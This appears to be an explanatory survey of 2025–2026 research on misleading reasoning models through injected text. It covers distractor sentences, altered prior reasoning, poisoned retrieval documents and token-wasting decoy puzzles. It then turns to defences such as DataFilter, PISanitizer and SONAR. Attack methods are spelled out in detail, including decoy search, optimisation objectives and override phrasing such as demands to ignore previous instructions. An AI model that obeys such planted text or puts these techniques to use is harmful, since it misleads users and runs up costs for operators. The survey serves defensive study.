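Text can mislead a model even when it contains neither a rule nor a command. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, a method of searching for sentences that cause errors when added to any maths problem. An attacker model kept altering problems until DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, got them wrong, and the researchers then tried the successful alterations on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Of the 574 altered problems that V3 got wrong, R1 also got 114 wrong. When the researchers checked altered problems by hand, only about 60%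 still had their original meaning. They extracted three reusable sentences from the valid cases: some advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

On 225 problems, these sentences raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of only about seven problems. The 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. The suggestive question doubled the error rate by itself and the savings advice raised it by 70%, while the cat fact had no effect on R1. The paper's abstract says that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of an error, which doesn't match this breakdown. The sentences also made R1's response more than twice as long in 16% of cases. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports increases in errors of up to 700% in tests that included Qwen 3 and Phi-4, but that figure means little without the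 original error rate.

Text that resembles the task does more harm than random text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Lost in the Noise* on 11 datasets, with no attacker involved. Adding a random document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score by 9%, while adding a passage that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it lowered the average by 38%. The score fell only from 88 to 83 on competition mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on questions that required combining several documents. This fits the earlier point that a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a claim in a document.

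Mathematics isn't immune, however. In *DAGGER*'s tests, distracting sentences cost specialised reasoning models 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on maths problems.

 *DAGGER* (2026) identifies sentences about people or things related to the problem as the most disruptive kind.

Agents may be especially vulnerable. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools improved their results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones. They suggest that agents rely on what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps.

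### Altered results and copied names

An attacker can also leave the reasoning steps intact and change only the result. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning on a problem and altered digits in the final result. They then gave a model the question and the altered reasoning, which they labelled as the model's previous thought. They tested only models that could solve the problem unaided. They named the weakness "Compromising Thought".

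In one case, R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The supplied reasoning had one wrong digit in the product. R1 worked through the long multiplication again and got every step right until the last addition, where it wrote down the supplied number instead of the correct sum.

Cui and colleagues scored each attempt from the number of altered digits, D, and the number of those that the model adopted, A:

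r = D / (2D − A)

A score of 0.5 means the model resisted completely, and a score of 1 means it adopted every altered digit. On word problems with one altered digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1, while o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini 0.5. Telling the models that the earlier thought was wrong and to ignore it lowered R1's average only to 0.83, left Kimi and Doubao at 1, and raised o3-mini's average to 0.75. Writing the same correction into the start of the model's own output worked better, lowering R1's average to 0.5.

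The models often spent less time reasoning when given a finished answer, in some cases over 60% less. They were better at spotting larger alterations. R1 also sometimes stopped without answering, but this could happen even when the supplied reasoning was its own and unaltered, so the false digits weren't the cause.

The evidence is thin because the tests used only six word problems and a small set of long sums. The researchers also put the altered reasoning directly into the prompt, so the tests don't show how well it would work from inside a web page or tool result.

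Another attack exploits the way reasoning models quote their input. A model that reviews a piece of code will usually repeat the names of its functions while it thinks. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Copy to Think*, searched for function names that would push the reasoning off course once the model had copied them. They call this a copy-guided attack. If t is the planted name, i the user's instruction, b and a the code before and after the name, and p the reasoning up to the point of copying, the attacker wants to maximise the probability of a chosen continuation y:

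P(y | i, b, t, a, p, t)

The name appears twice because the model reads it first in the code and then in its own reasoning. The continuation could be a false statement that the code is vulnerable, an unjustified refusal or an endless loop.

So far this attack is closer to a proof of concept than a practical threat. Li and colleagues needed access to the model's internals, and their main experiments used one 35-line program and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they fixed both the user's instruction and the reasoning before the copied name, the search for a working name took about six hours per case and failed for two of the five target effects. A real attacker would rarely know either the instruction or the reasoning in advance. Li and colleagues estimated that it would take 80 days to find a name that worked after varied reasoning, and over 8,000 days to find one that also worked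 for varied instructions.

### Poisoned documents

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the best matches to a model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to influence the answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, did this with a single document per question. They observed how the target model usually opens its reasoning, reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, then had another model write a document that followed the same pattern towards a false answer. If the document failed, the attacking model used the target's reasoning to diagnose the failure and revised the document, up to three times.

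The attack succeeds only if the system retrieves the document and the document then misleads the model, so the overall success rate is the product of these two rates. For Qwen3 on one set of 100 questions, the two rates were 97% and 82.5%, giving an overall rate of 80%. Across three sets of questions, the overall rate ranged from 52% to 80% on Qwen3 and GLM-4.5.

Training a model to reason seems to help it resist injected commands but not imitation reasoning. Song and colleagues compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with a reasoning model of similar size. A document that ordered the model to ignore its context and give the false answer succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the reasoning model. Imitation reasoning succeeded 72% and 74% of the time, respectively.

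This comparison favours the new attack, because only that attack went through rounds of revision. Without revision, the imitation reasoning succeeded 56% of the time on the reasoning model, while a document of plain false information succeeded 51% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 questions. Among documents the system retrieved, the gap was wider, at 76% to 52%. Song and colleagues didn't test the same argument in a different style, so their results can't show whether the model responded to the style or the argument.

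An attacker may not need access to the target model to imitate its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) suggests writing one example by hand and having another model copy the example's form.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that splits a false claim across several documents. Each document looks unrelated to the question, but the model reaches the false conclusion by combining them. In the paper's example, two documents together imply that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup, although France won it. A filter that examined each document separately might find nothing to remove. However, genuine documents that answer the question directly can outweigh the planted hints.

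False information is hard to filter out, even in a single document. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted false answers without explicit instructions in documents given to Qwen3-4B, and the attack succeeded 81% of the time. Two sanitisers, DataFilter and PISanitizer, lowered this to 78% and 67%, and the detector PIGuard left it at 81%. Another detector stopped almost every attack but blocked so many clean documents that the system could no longer answer any questions. According to Geng and colleagues, these failures occurred because neither the model nor the defences could check whether the information was true.

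## How can injected text make a model waste its reasoning?

In a slowdown attack, injected text makes a model reason far more than its task needs, which can do harm even when the user gets a correct answer. The extra reasoning takes time and costs money, and users rarely see it because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full chains of thought. CatAttack's irrelevant sentences also lengthened responses, but only as a side effect. The main attack designed to lengthen reasoning is *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), first released in February 2025 and revised in 2026 with tests on newer models.

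### A puzzle in the source material

The attacker adds a decoy, a laborious but harmless problem, to a page the model will read. In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. With the normal Wikipedia article, the model reasons for 384 tokens and answers that nobody has landed there. If the attacker puts a decoy in front of the article, the model solves the decoy first and uses 10,624 tokens before giving the same answer.

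Let q be the user's question and z the outside content. R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes, and A(q, z) is its answer. The attacker looks for content z* that makes the reasoning as long as possible while the answer stays about the same:

z* = argmax over z′ of E[R(q, z′)], subject to A(q, z′) ≈ A(q, z)

E is the average over repeated runs, since the length of the reasoning varies. The condition on the answer keeps the attack hidden, because a wrong answer might lead the user to inspect the source. Whoever pays for the tokens bears the cost. For a chatbot with a free tier or a flat subscription, that is the company running it, and the user notices only a slower reply.

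### Why a Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to three reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1) and averaged the number of reasoning tokens:

| Decoy | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
| Markov decision process | 14,932 |
| ARC puzzles | 11,200 |
| 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench questions | 2,030 |

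The Sudoku took the models more than twice as much reasoning as an olympiad problem, even though far more people can solve a Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because a model can check its work more easily in a Sudoku, where it can try a digit, find a conflict in the row, and go back to try another. In an olympiad problem, it often can't tell whether a step was right, so it has little reason to go back. The researchers haven't confirmed this explanation, and a Sudoku may also take longer because it has so many cells to fill.

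Most of their experiments used Markov decision processes, which describe something that moves between states and collects a reward at each one. The decoy lists several recorded runs and asks for the value of each state. To find this, the model averages sums of the form

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.5 and the rewards are 2, 4 and 8, then G = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Each sum is easy to do and to check, but there are a lot of them.

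An attacker can then search for decoys that make the model reason for even longer. The attacker gives a language model a few of the best decoys so far and has it write variants. Each variant is run several times on a dummy question and scored by the average logarithm of the token count, which keeps one unusually long run from dominating the score. The search doesn't need access to the target model, because decoys tuned on one model can work on another. Decoys tuned on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys tuned on R1 itself (10.5-fold). Transfer was sometimes much weaker. For example, decoys tuned on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold.

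The injected text must also give the model a reason to solve the decoy. Kumar and colleagues found that models tended to ignore a bare instruction to solve it silently, so the researchers made a trivial feature of the answer, such as one extra word, depend on the solution. This didn't always work. With one wording, the model called the task inappropriate and answered from the source alone. With another, the decoy was so long that the model skipped most of the calculation and assumed a result.

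A generic decoy can go into any page unchanged. A fitted decoy refers to the page's subject and makes it seem that the model must solve the decoy to get information the user needs. Fitted decoys take more work to write, but they are harder to remove cleanly.

### How much longer the models reasoned

The largest tests used generic decoys on nine models. FreshQA contains factual questions with Wikipedia pages as context, SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has questions that require deductions from long stories, such as murder mysteries. The largest increases in reasoning were 13-fold on FreshQA, 46-fold on SQuAD and 12-fold on MuSR.

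These multiples exaggerate the difference between the datasets. Under attack, o1 used about 7,150 reasoning tokens on FreshQA and 7,440 on SQuAD, compared with 570 and 160 normally. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens on each dataset, and the SQuAD multiple is larger mainly because the original questions needed so little reasoning. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) criticises the attack because it depends on the inserted problem and so can't force endless reasoning. The paper's alternative attack can, but the attacker has to plant a backdoor in the model first.

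The attack had little effect on some models' token counts. On MuSR's team-allocation stories, for example, DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 440 to 600. Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points, but the attack didn't always preserve the answer. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, and Grok's fell from 100% to 90% on SQuAD.

Fitted decoys that had also gone through the search increased GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA 27.7-fold, which is why the paper's conclusion gives a 27-fold increase for FreshQA while its abstract gives 13-fold. The same kind of decoy increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 23.3-fold, but R1's accuracy dropped from 90% to 80% and more of its answers mentioned the decoy.

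Images had a smaller effect. Adding irrelevant details to images, such as text in other languages, increased reasoning by 1.5 to 2.7 times on three models.

### Coding agents and newer models

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in 90 small programming projects, such as a blackjack game. They put them in README files, in code, or in skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular type of task. The agents' finished programs passed every unit test. The table gives their average reasoning tokens:

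| Agent | No attack | README | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |

The largest average increase is therefore 12.7-fold, for skill files in OpenCode. The introduction and conclusion give the same figure, but the abstract gives 17-fold. On one blackjack task in OpenCode, the token count rose from 215 to 9,693, a 45-fold increase.

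Counting only reasoning tokens understates the damage to Codex and Claude Code, because a poisoned skill file also made the agents write extra files to solve the decoy task. Claude Code's output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500, so it looks much less robust when all tokens are counted than when only reasoning tokens are.

The paper argues that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. The paper calls this a 1.3-fold increase, but the ratio is about 1.65. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 tokens, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7.

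The comparison starts with o3-mini, which makes the trend look clearer than it is. The older o1 used about 7,150 tokens on FreshQA under attack, roughly twice as many as GPT-5. A model could also use more tokens under attack because it reasons longer about everything. Still, the evidence shows that two years of development haven't removed the problem.

### What a poisoned page costs

The paper gives a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, and providers charge for reasoning as output. Using the FreshQA averages, the reasoning for one question costs:

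- without a decoy: 560 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0056
- with a decoy: 3,610 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0361

The difference is about three cents per question, or about $3,050 daily if a popular page were used in answering 100,000 questions a day. Fable 5's 3,900 tokens cost 19.5 cents per question at the $50 per million tokens that the paper gives.

The paper also describes Fable 5 as more than 16 times as expensive per token as Claude 3.7, based on prices of $50 and $3. The $3 appears to be Claude 3.7's input price. Its output price was $15, so the ratio of output prices is about 3.3.

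### Guardrails, filtering and paraphrasing

Kumar and colleagues first tested three guardrail products that screen a model's input: Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard. None flagged the generic decoy, which should be the easier kind to recognise. A maths puzzle contains nothing harmful and none of the strange strings that these products often screen for. The researchers think a detector built to find out-of-place problems could catch it.

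They then tried two ways of rewriting the content before the model read it. In the first, GPT-4o deleted whatever seemed irrelevant to the user's question. In the second, a model paraphrased the whole text. The tests used MuSR:

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted | 450 | 30% |
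| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted | 820 | 40% |

Filtering removed the slowdown caused by fitted decoys, but it halved accuracy because the attacker had tied the decoy to facts that the answer needed. With generic decoys, the reasoning stayed almost as long after filtering, and the answers were about the decoy instead of the story, which suggests that the filter kept the wrong part.

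Paraphrasing did better. It cut reasoning on generic decoys to less than half the normal amount, though accuracy was 10 points below normal. Fitted decoys still made the model reason 1.5 times as long as normal. The paper's conclusion that these defences are "largely ineffective" seems too harsh for paraphrasing.

The accuracy figures are questionable, however. For filtering with a fitted decoy, accuracy is 40% in the text but 30% in the table. The text later describes the loss as roughly half, which fits the table. In the table, accuracy also rises from 60% to 100% when the undefended model is attacked, whereas in the larger tests the generic decoy never raised accuracy on these stories by more than 10 points. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 10, so the test may have included very few questions. The token counts are probably more reliable than the accuracy figures, but neither are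 reliable enough to rank the defences precisely.

### Other teams find the same weakness

Li, Mu and colleagues rebuilt these decoys for agents that shop online, handle email and operate a computer.

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decoys multiplied reasoning tokens by 3.3 to 11.2 once an agent had opened the attacker's page. Tasks that normally took under 40 seconds took 105 to 350 seconds, and accuracy fell by at most five points. The team also wrote a version that told the agent to keep reasoning at length in later steps. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, and counted only visible reasoning.

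Self-contradictory documents can also slow a model down, without any puzzle. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, planted documents of this kind. A document might state that exactly two of three claims are true while its evidence supports only one, and the model keeps trying to reconcile them. One such document per question lengthened reasoning 5.3-fold to 24.7-fold on five commercial models. Qwen-Plus went from about 2,250 tokens to 55,700 on one dataset. Accuracy improved, perhaps because one of the conflicting claims contained the reference answer. Contradictions are also common in honest sources, so a filter could hardly delete them all.

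*SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) used poisoned skill files to make coding agents do unnecessary work, such as repeated checks and retries. The study counted all tokens, including input, and kept the attempt that used the most tokens for each task. On average, these attempts used 5.4 to 10.1 times as many tokens as normal, and the worst used almost 76 times as many. In one simple task on GPT-5.5, the agent ran 28 commands instead of 3, and the cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

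### Setting a reasoning budget

Kumar and colleagues suggest two further defences, which they didn't test. One is to monitor the chain of thought. The model solves the decoy there in full, so a smaller model could check for work unrelated to the user's question, but this might fail if the reasoning became cryptic.

The other approach is to set a reasoning limit before the model reads anything untrusted. The system would estimate how many tokens the task needs from the user's question alone, then apply that limit once the web page is in the prompt. The attacker couldn't influence this estimate, but if it were also based on the page, a hard problem placed there might raise the limit.

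The weakness of this idea is that it is often hard to tell from a question how much work it requires. A request to summarise a contract could refer to one page or two hundred, and a limit high enough for the longer contract would still let a decoy in the shorter one waste a lot of reasoning.

A budget also has to be enforced by software to guarantee a maximum. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such limits from prompts that only ask a model to be brief. OpenAI lets developers choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, but even at low effort, a decoy increased o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940.

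Zhang and colleagues tested the second kind against their contradictory documents. They asked the model to be concise or to stay under a stated number of tokens, and separately tried a filter on the retrieved documents. The figures are multiples of normal reasoning:

| Model | No defence | "Be concise" | Stated budget | Document filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
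| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Every defence helped on every model, but none brought reasoning back to normal. Asking for brevity worked better than stating a budget on four of the five models. Adding that request takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing even though it offers no guarantee.

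Zheng and Chen tested an enforced limit that stopped each agent once it had written twice as many output tokens as the task normally needed. Total token use fell to 1.2–1.4 times normal, but agents completed only 48–68% of the tasks, compared with 80–92% under the same attack without a limit. The agents had presumably used much of their allowance on the attacker's extra work. A strict limit therefore controls token use but can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed slowly. Real operators would also find the limit harder to set, because they wouldn't know in advance how many tokens each task normally needs.

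Enforced limits still have one advantage over detectors because they don't need to recognise an attack. Gu and colleagues cite *ReasoningBomb* (2026), an attack in which users themselves submit prompts that cause very long reasoning. It got past the detectors in its tests more than 98% of the time. No third party is involved in that attack, but a detector would have the same difficulty with a harmless-looking puzzle on a web page. As of September 2026, Gu and colleagues considered it an open question how well reasoning budgets would withstand attackers who adapt to them.

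Limiting the reasoning in each call doesn't limit the whole task, because an agent rereads earlier tool results every time it queries the model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a separate team, calculated how this adds up. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process this many input tokens in total:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With 20 calls and results of 5,000 tokens each, the second term is 950,000 tokens, although the 19 results contain only 95,000. An attacker who controls a tool can exploit this by returning long results and encouraging further calls.

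The team's defence runs in the agent's software and, before each new call, checks the size of the prompt, how fast it is growing, the number of further calls and the total spending. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. In a separate live test, it blocked all 10 attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. Of 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for tool servers and related software that the researchers examined, only 17 had any safeguard of this kind and only one limited cost.

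## What does input sanitisation do, and how well do filters score on standard tests?

Input sanitisation acts after a tool returns a page or file and before the model reads it. A spending limit takes effect only after the model has read the planted text.

### Five kinds of sanitiser

Suppose a resident asks an agent to summarise the council's page about bin collections, and someone has planted an instruction on that page to email files to a stranger. A sanitiser could handle the page in five ways:

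- It could normalise the characters. Software strips out characters that take up no space on screen, converts lookalike letters to their standard forms, and drops text that the page's styling hides from people. This requires no judgement about meaning, but it leaves a command in ordinary visible prose untouched.
- It could block the page after detection. A detector labels the page as injected or clean, and the agent receives an error message instead of an injected page. The resident then gets no summary, even if only one sentence was bad.
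- It could delete the suspect passages. A content filter removes the planted instruction and passes on the collection days.
- It could paraphrase the page. A model rewrites everything in neutral language, which should turn commands into descriptions or lose them altogether.
- It could extract typed fields. The agent receives only the values it needs, each in a fixed format, such as a date for the next collection and a sum of money for the fee. A command doesn't fit in a date field.

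All five work in front of any model, which is their main attraction. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares them with two more demanding approaches. Retraining a model to resist injections requires access to its weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. Redesigning the agent so that untrusted data can't affect its choice of actions takes a lot of work from each developer and isn't possible for some tasks. A sanitiser avoids both problems, and a developer can switch it off where no outsider can write to the input.

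### Why escaping works for databases but not for prose

Sanitisation is an old idea in web security. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its filter to the defence against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command.

A website might look up a customer by putting the surname between quotation marks, as in `surname = 'Smith'`. If the surname is O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the surname and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this to insert a real command. Escaping prevents this by doubling the apostrophe, which gives `'O''Brien'`. The database's grammar defines a doubled apostrophe as an ordinary character inside a name, so the rule works for every possible surname, and the software never has to decide whether a surname looks suspicious. The database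 still stores the name as O'Brien.

A language model has no formal grammar for the content it reads. Software can stop outsiders from forging the special tokens that mark roles, the nearest equivalent to escaping an apostrophe in a database query. But a model may still follow a plain-language command inside a correctly tagged tool result. Geng and colleagues conclude that a sanitiser for language models has to identify a passage's purpose, because no clear boundary separates instructions from data.

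The wording alone often doesn't show whether text is an instruction or data. "Send the report to Anna by Friday" is an instruction when the user types it, but it's data when it appears in a to-do list that the user wants summarised. AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks introduced earlier, includes an email with such a list. A sanitiser for prose will therefore sometimes miss a planted command and sometimes damage legitimate text, whereas escaping can guarantee that data isn't treated as instructions.

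### How DataFilter works

Wang and colleagues built DataFilter, a content filter, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model. The filter reads the user's instruction and the untrusted text, separated by a special token, and outputs the text without the injected parts. The user's instruction helps it distinguish the two uses of a sentence like the one about Anna.

The researchers trained the filter on examples with known answers. If u is the user's instruction, x the untrusted text and x_clean the same text without the injection, training minimises the loss

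L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | u, x)

where θ stands for the filter's weights. The loss is small when the filter gives the correct clean text a high probability. As the filter writes one token at a time, the loss is a sum with one term per token. If the clean text has three tokens and the filter gives each a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.32. If it gives the third token only 0.1, perhaps because it is inclined to copy the attacker's command instead, the loss rises to about 2.51. Training pushes the weights towards copying honest text exactly and skipping the rest.

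The examples came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, about 19,000 of which come with some text to work on. The researchers prepared them as follows:

1. Keep one clean copy of every example, for which the correct output is the unchanged text. This teaches the filter to leave honest text alone.
2. Make three more copies with simulated injections, using an instruction borrowed from another example. One copy contains the bare instruction, one adds a demand to ignore what came before, and one puts a fake answer first so that the original task seems finished.
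3. Vary the position. The injection goes at the start of the text in 20% of cases, at the end in 20%, and at a random point in the remaining 60%.
4. Truncate some of the honest text before adding the injection. In 10% of cases the last third goes, in 10% the last half, and in 15% all of it.

Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then made up a continuation of the text, as models trained to complete passages tend to do. The truncated samples fix this by training the model to stop where the input stops, even mid-sentence. Early versions could also repeat their output endlessly, so the researchers added a new token to mark the end of the cleaned text.

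Tools often return results in JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to organise data into named values. Rewriting a whole JSON result can break this structure, so the software around DataFilter takes the result apart, filters each name and value separately, and puts it back together.

### DataFilter's scores on AgentDojo

Wang and colleagues tested several defences on a GPT-4o agent. The table shows attack success rates for the two strongest static attacks they tested, and then the agent's utility without an attack. One attack presents the command as an important message, and the other also uses details such as the user's name.

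| Defence | Important instructions | Tool knowledge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 25.9% | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 36.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 2.5% | 0.4% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% |

PromptGuard is a small classifier from Meta. DataSentinel uses a model deliberately made easy to mislead with injected instructions, and prompts it to repeat a code while it processes the text. If the model doesn't repeat the code, DataSentinel treats this as a sign that the text contains a competing instruction. PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-4.1, to quote any injection it finds, then deletes the closest match from the text.

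Both filters stopped nearly all the attacks, and DataFilter did less damage to ordinary work. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so DataFilter's loss of two percentage points amounts to about two tasks, compared with nine for PromptArmor. GPT-4o's results vary somewhat from run to run, so a two-task difference could easily be chance. On the weakest attack, a plain instruction, PromptArmor let nothing through and DataFilter let through 1.2%. Wang and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of PromptArmor because its developers hadn't released the code.

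The detectors did worse on both counts. On InjecAgent, another set of tests with simulated tools, PromptGuard reduced attack success from 38.6% to 0.1% when the injection began with an emphatic demand to ignore all previous instructions. Without that opening, it reduced the success of the same kind of injection only from 34.4% to 33.8%. PromptGuard had apparently learned to recognise the opening phrase. PromptArmor had a similar gap in a third test, in which a small Llama model answered ordinary questions. Attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 2.1% of the time, but attacks that began with a fake answer succeeded 44.1% of the time. DataFilter kept the success rate below 5% for all six types of attack in that test, although its training had included simpler versions of some of them.

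Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the filter that didn't receive the user's instruction. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against this version because it deleted every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones that the task needed. Receiving the user's instruction makes the filter slightly less secure but much more useful.

These scores are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models resist many of the standard attacks without a filter, so adding one improves their scores less on these tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds about 4% to both the cost and the running time of an agent based on GPT-5.1. The filter works less well when the user's prompt is long, so a developer may have to give it a shortened version of the request.

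### Finding the text that a model would obey

PISanitizer looks for injections in long documents, where a planted sentence may be a tiny fraction of the text. It relies on attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the token it is writing. The method has five steps:

1. Give the untrusted text to a small Llama model, along with an instruction to do whatever the text says.
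2. Have the model write a single token of its response.
3. Measure how much attention that token pays to each token in the text. Each layer of the model has several sets of attention weights, called heads. If a_k is the weight on token k in one head, the method averages a_k over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer average as the token's score.
4. Smooth the scores, group nearby peaks together, and delete the highest-scoring group if it passes a threshold.
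5. Repeat until nothing more passes the threshold, up to five times.

Telling the small model to obey makes an injection that compels models to follow it easier to find, because the injection will attract a lot of attention in step 2. The instruction to obey also protects honest text. When Geng and colleagues replaced it with the user's question, the small model's attention went to the passages that answered the question, and the filter deleted them. The score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

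The filter was tested on six tasks with long documents, against a strong static attack that combines several tricks. Each task has its own quality score from 0 to 1.

| Task | Quality without attack: none / DataFilter / PISanitizer | Attack success: none / DataFilter / PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.32 / 0.20 / 0.32 | 92% / 28% / 0% |
| Questions across several documents | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.59 | 66% / 27% / 1% |
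| Summarising a government report | 0.34 / 0.31 / 0.34 | 97% / 30% / 0% |
| Summarising several news stories | 0.28 / 0.27 / 0.28 | 91% / 24% / 0% |
| Completing computer code | 0.42 / 0.27 / 0.42 | 73% / 0% / 0% |
| Finding the passage a summary describes | 1.00 / 0.33 / 1.00 | 27% / 18% / 1% |

DataFilter reduced the score on the last task by two thirds even without an attack, though it had seemed almost harmless on AgentDojo. It had learned to copy only short texts, so the long documents were unlike its training data. PISanitizer removed less than one token on average from a clean document. When a document contained an injection, it deleted about 90% of the injected tokens, and about 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected.

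The table covers a small Llama model, but the results held for larger models. When GPT-5 completed code, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with PISanitizer.

DataSentinel and another detector, AttentionTracker, flagged all of these documents, both clean and injected, so their labels gave no information about which were injected. PromptGuard flagged no clean documents but missed between 50% and 99% of the injected ones, depending on the task.

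### Finding sentences that don't belong

In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) present SONAR, a system that uses a classifier to read two sentences and estimate the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They avoid using a text-generating model as the filter because an injection could take over that model too. The classifier can't carry out an instruction because it only outputs these three probabilities.

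For the user's instruction I and each sentence S in the untrusted text, SONAR computes two numbers:

a = P(I implies S) − P(I contradicts S)

c = P(S contradicts I)

A harmless sentence about bin collections neither follows from a request for a summary nor contradicts it, so a and c both stay close to zero. An instruction to abandon the summary should have a low a and a high c. SONAR then converts both numbers to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the document's average. The suspicion score is q = z(c) + z(−a). A sentence becomes a seed for deletion if its score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's mean, or if it reads strongly like a command.

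SONAR also deletes neighbouring sentences that fit poorly with the request or connect closely to a seed. With a Llama 3 model, attacks that told it to ignore its instructions succeeded 1.4% of the time against the full system, but 25.5% when SONAR deleted only the seeds. The full system kept the success rate below 2% for all four main types of attack. It did less well on a separate benchmark's coding task, where 15% of attacks succeeded, though the next best defence let through 36.5%.

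SONAR nearly always deletes something. If no sentence stands out, it removes the most suspicious one anyway, unless that would leave nothing. On clean inputs this lowered the task score by about four percentage points on average across five models. Datta and colleagues consider this a small loss, but the clean texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so one sentence was often a large part of the material. By design, the score measures whether the model attempted the right task, not whether its answer was correct. A summary that had lost an important fact could still score well, so the deletions may do more damage than the drop in score suggests.

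### Paraphrasing and extracting fields

In the same study, paraphrasing had a low attack success rate and a high task score, but Datta and colleagues found that in 82.7% of cases the paraphrasing model had carried out the injected task itself. The command never reached the main model, so the test counted these cases as successes for the defence. This might be tolerable if the paraphrasing model has no tools, but its output still contains the result of the attacker's task and may have lost the legitimate content.

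Extraction gives the main model much less text to misread. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, built a module called ParseData that prompts a model before each tool call to specify the expected data, its format and its limits. For example, an age should be a number between 0 and 120. After the call, a model extracts only the data that meets these requirements.

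Some tasks need a long passage, such as the body of an email. For these, a second module called CheckTool gives the passage to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, CheckTool treats the passage as suspect and has the model remove the text that prompted the call.

With both modules running, attacks almost never succeeded on AgentDojo, but the agents lost much of their usefulness. This table uses the version of the attack that presents its command as an important message.

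| Model | Attack success: none / both modules | Utility without attack: none / both modules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% / 0.5% | 61.9% / 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% / 0.0% | 49.5% / 28.9% |
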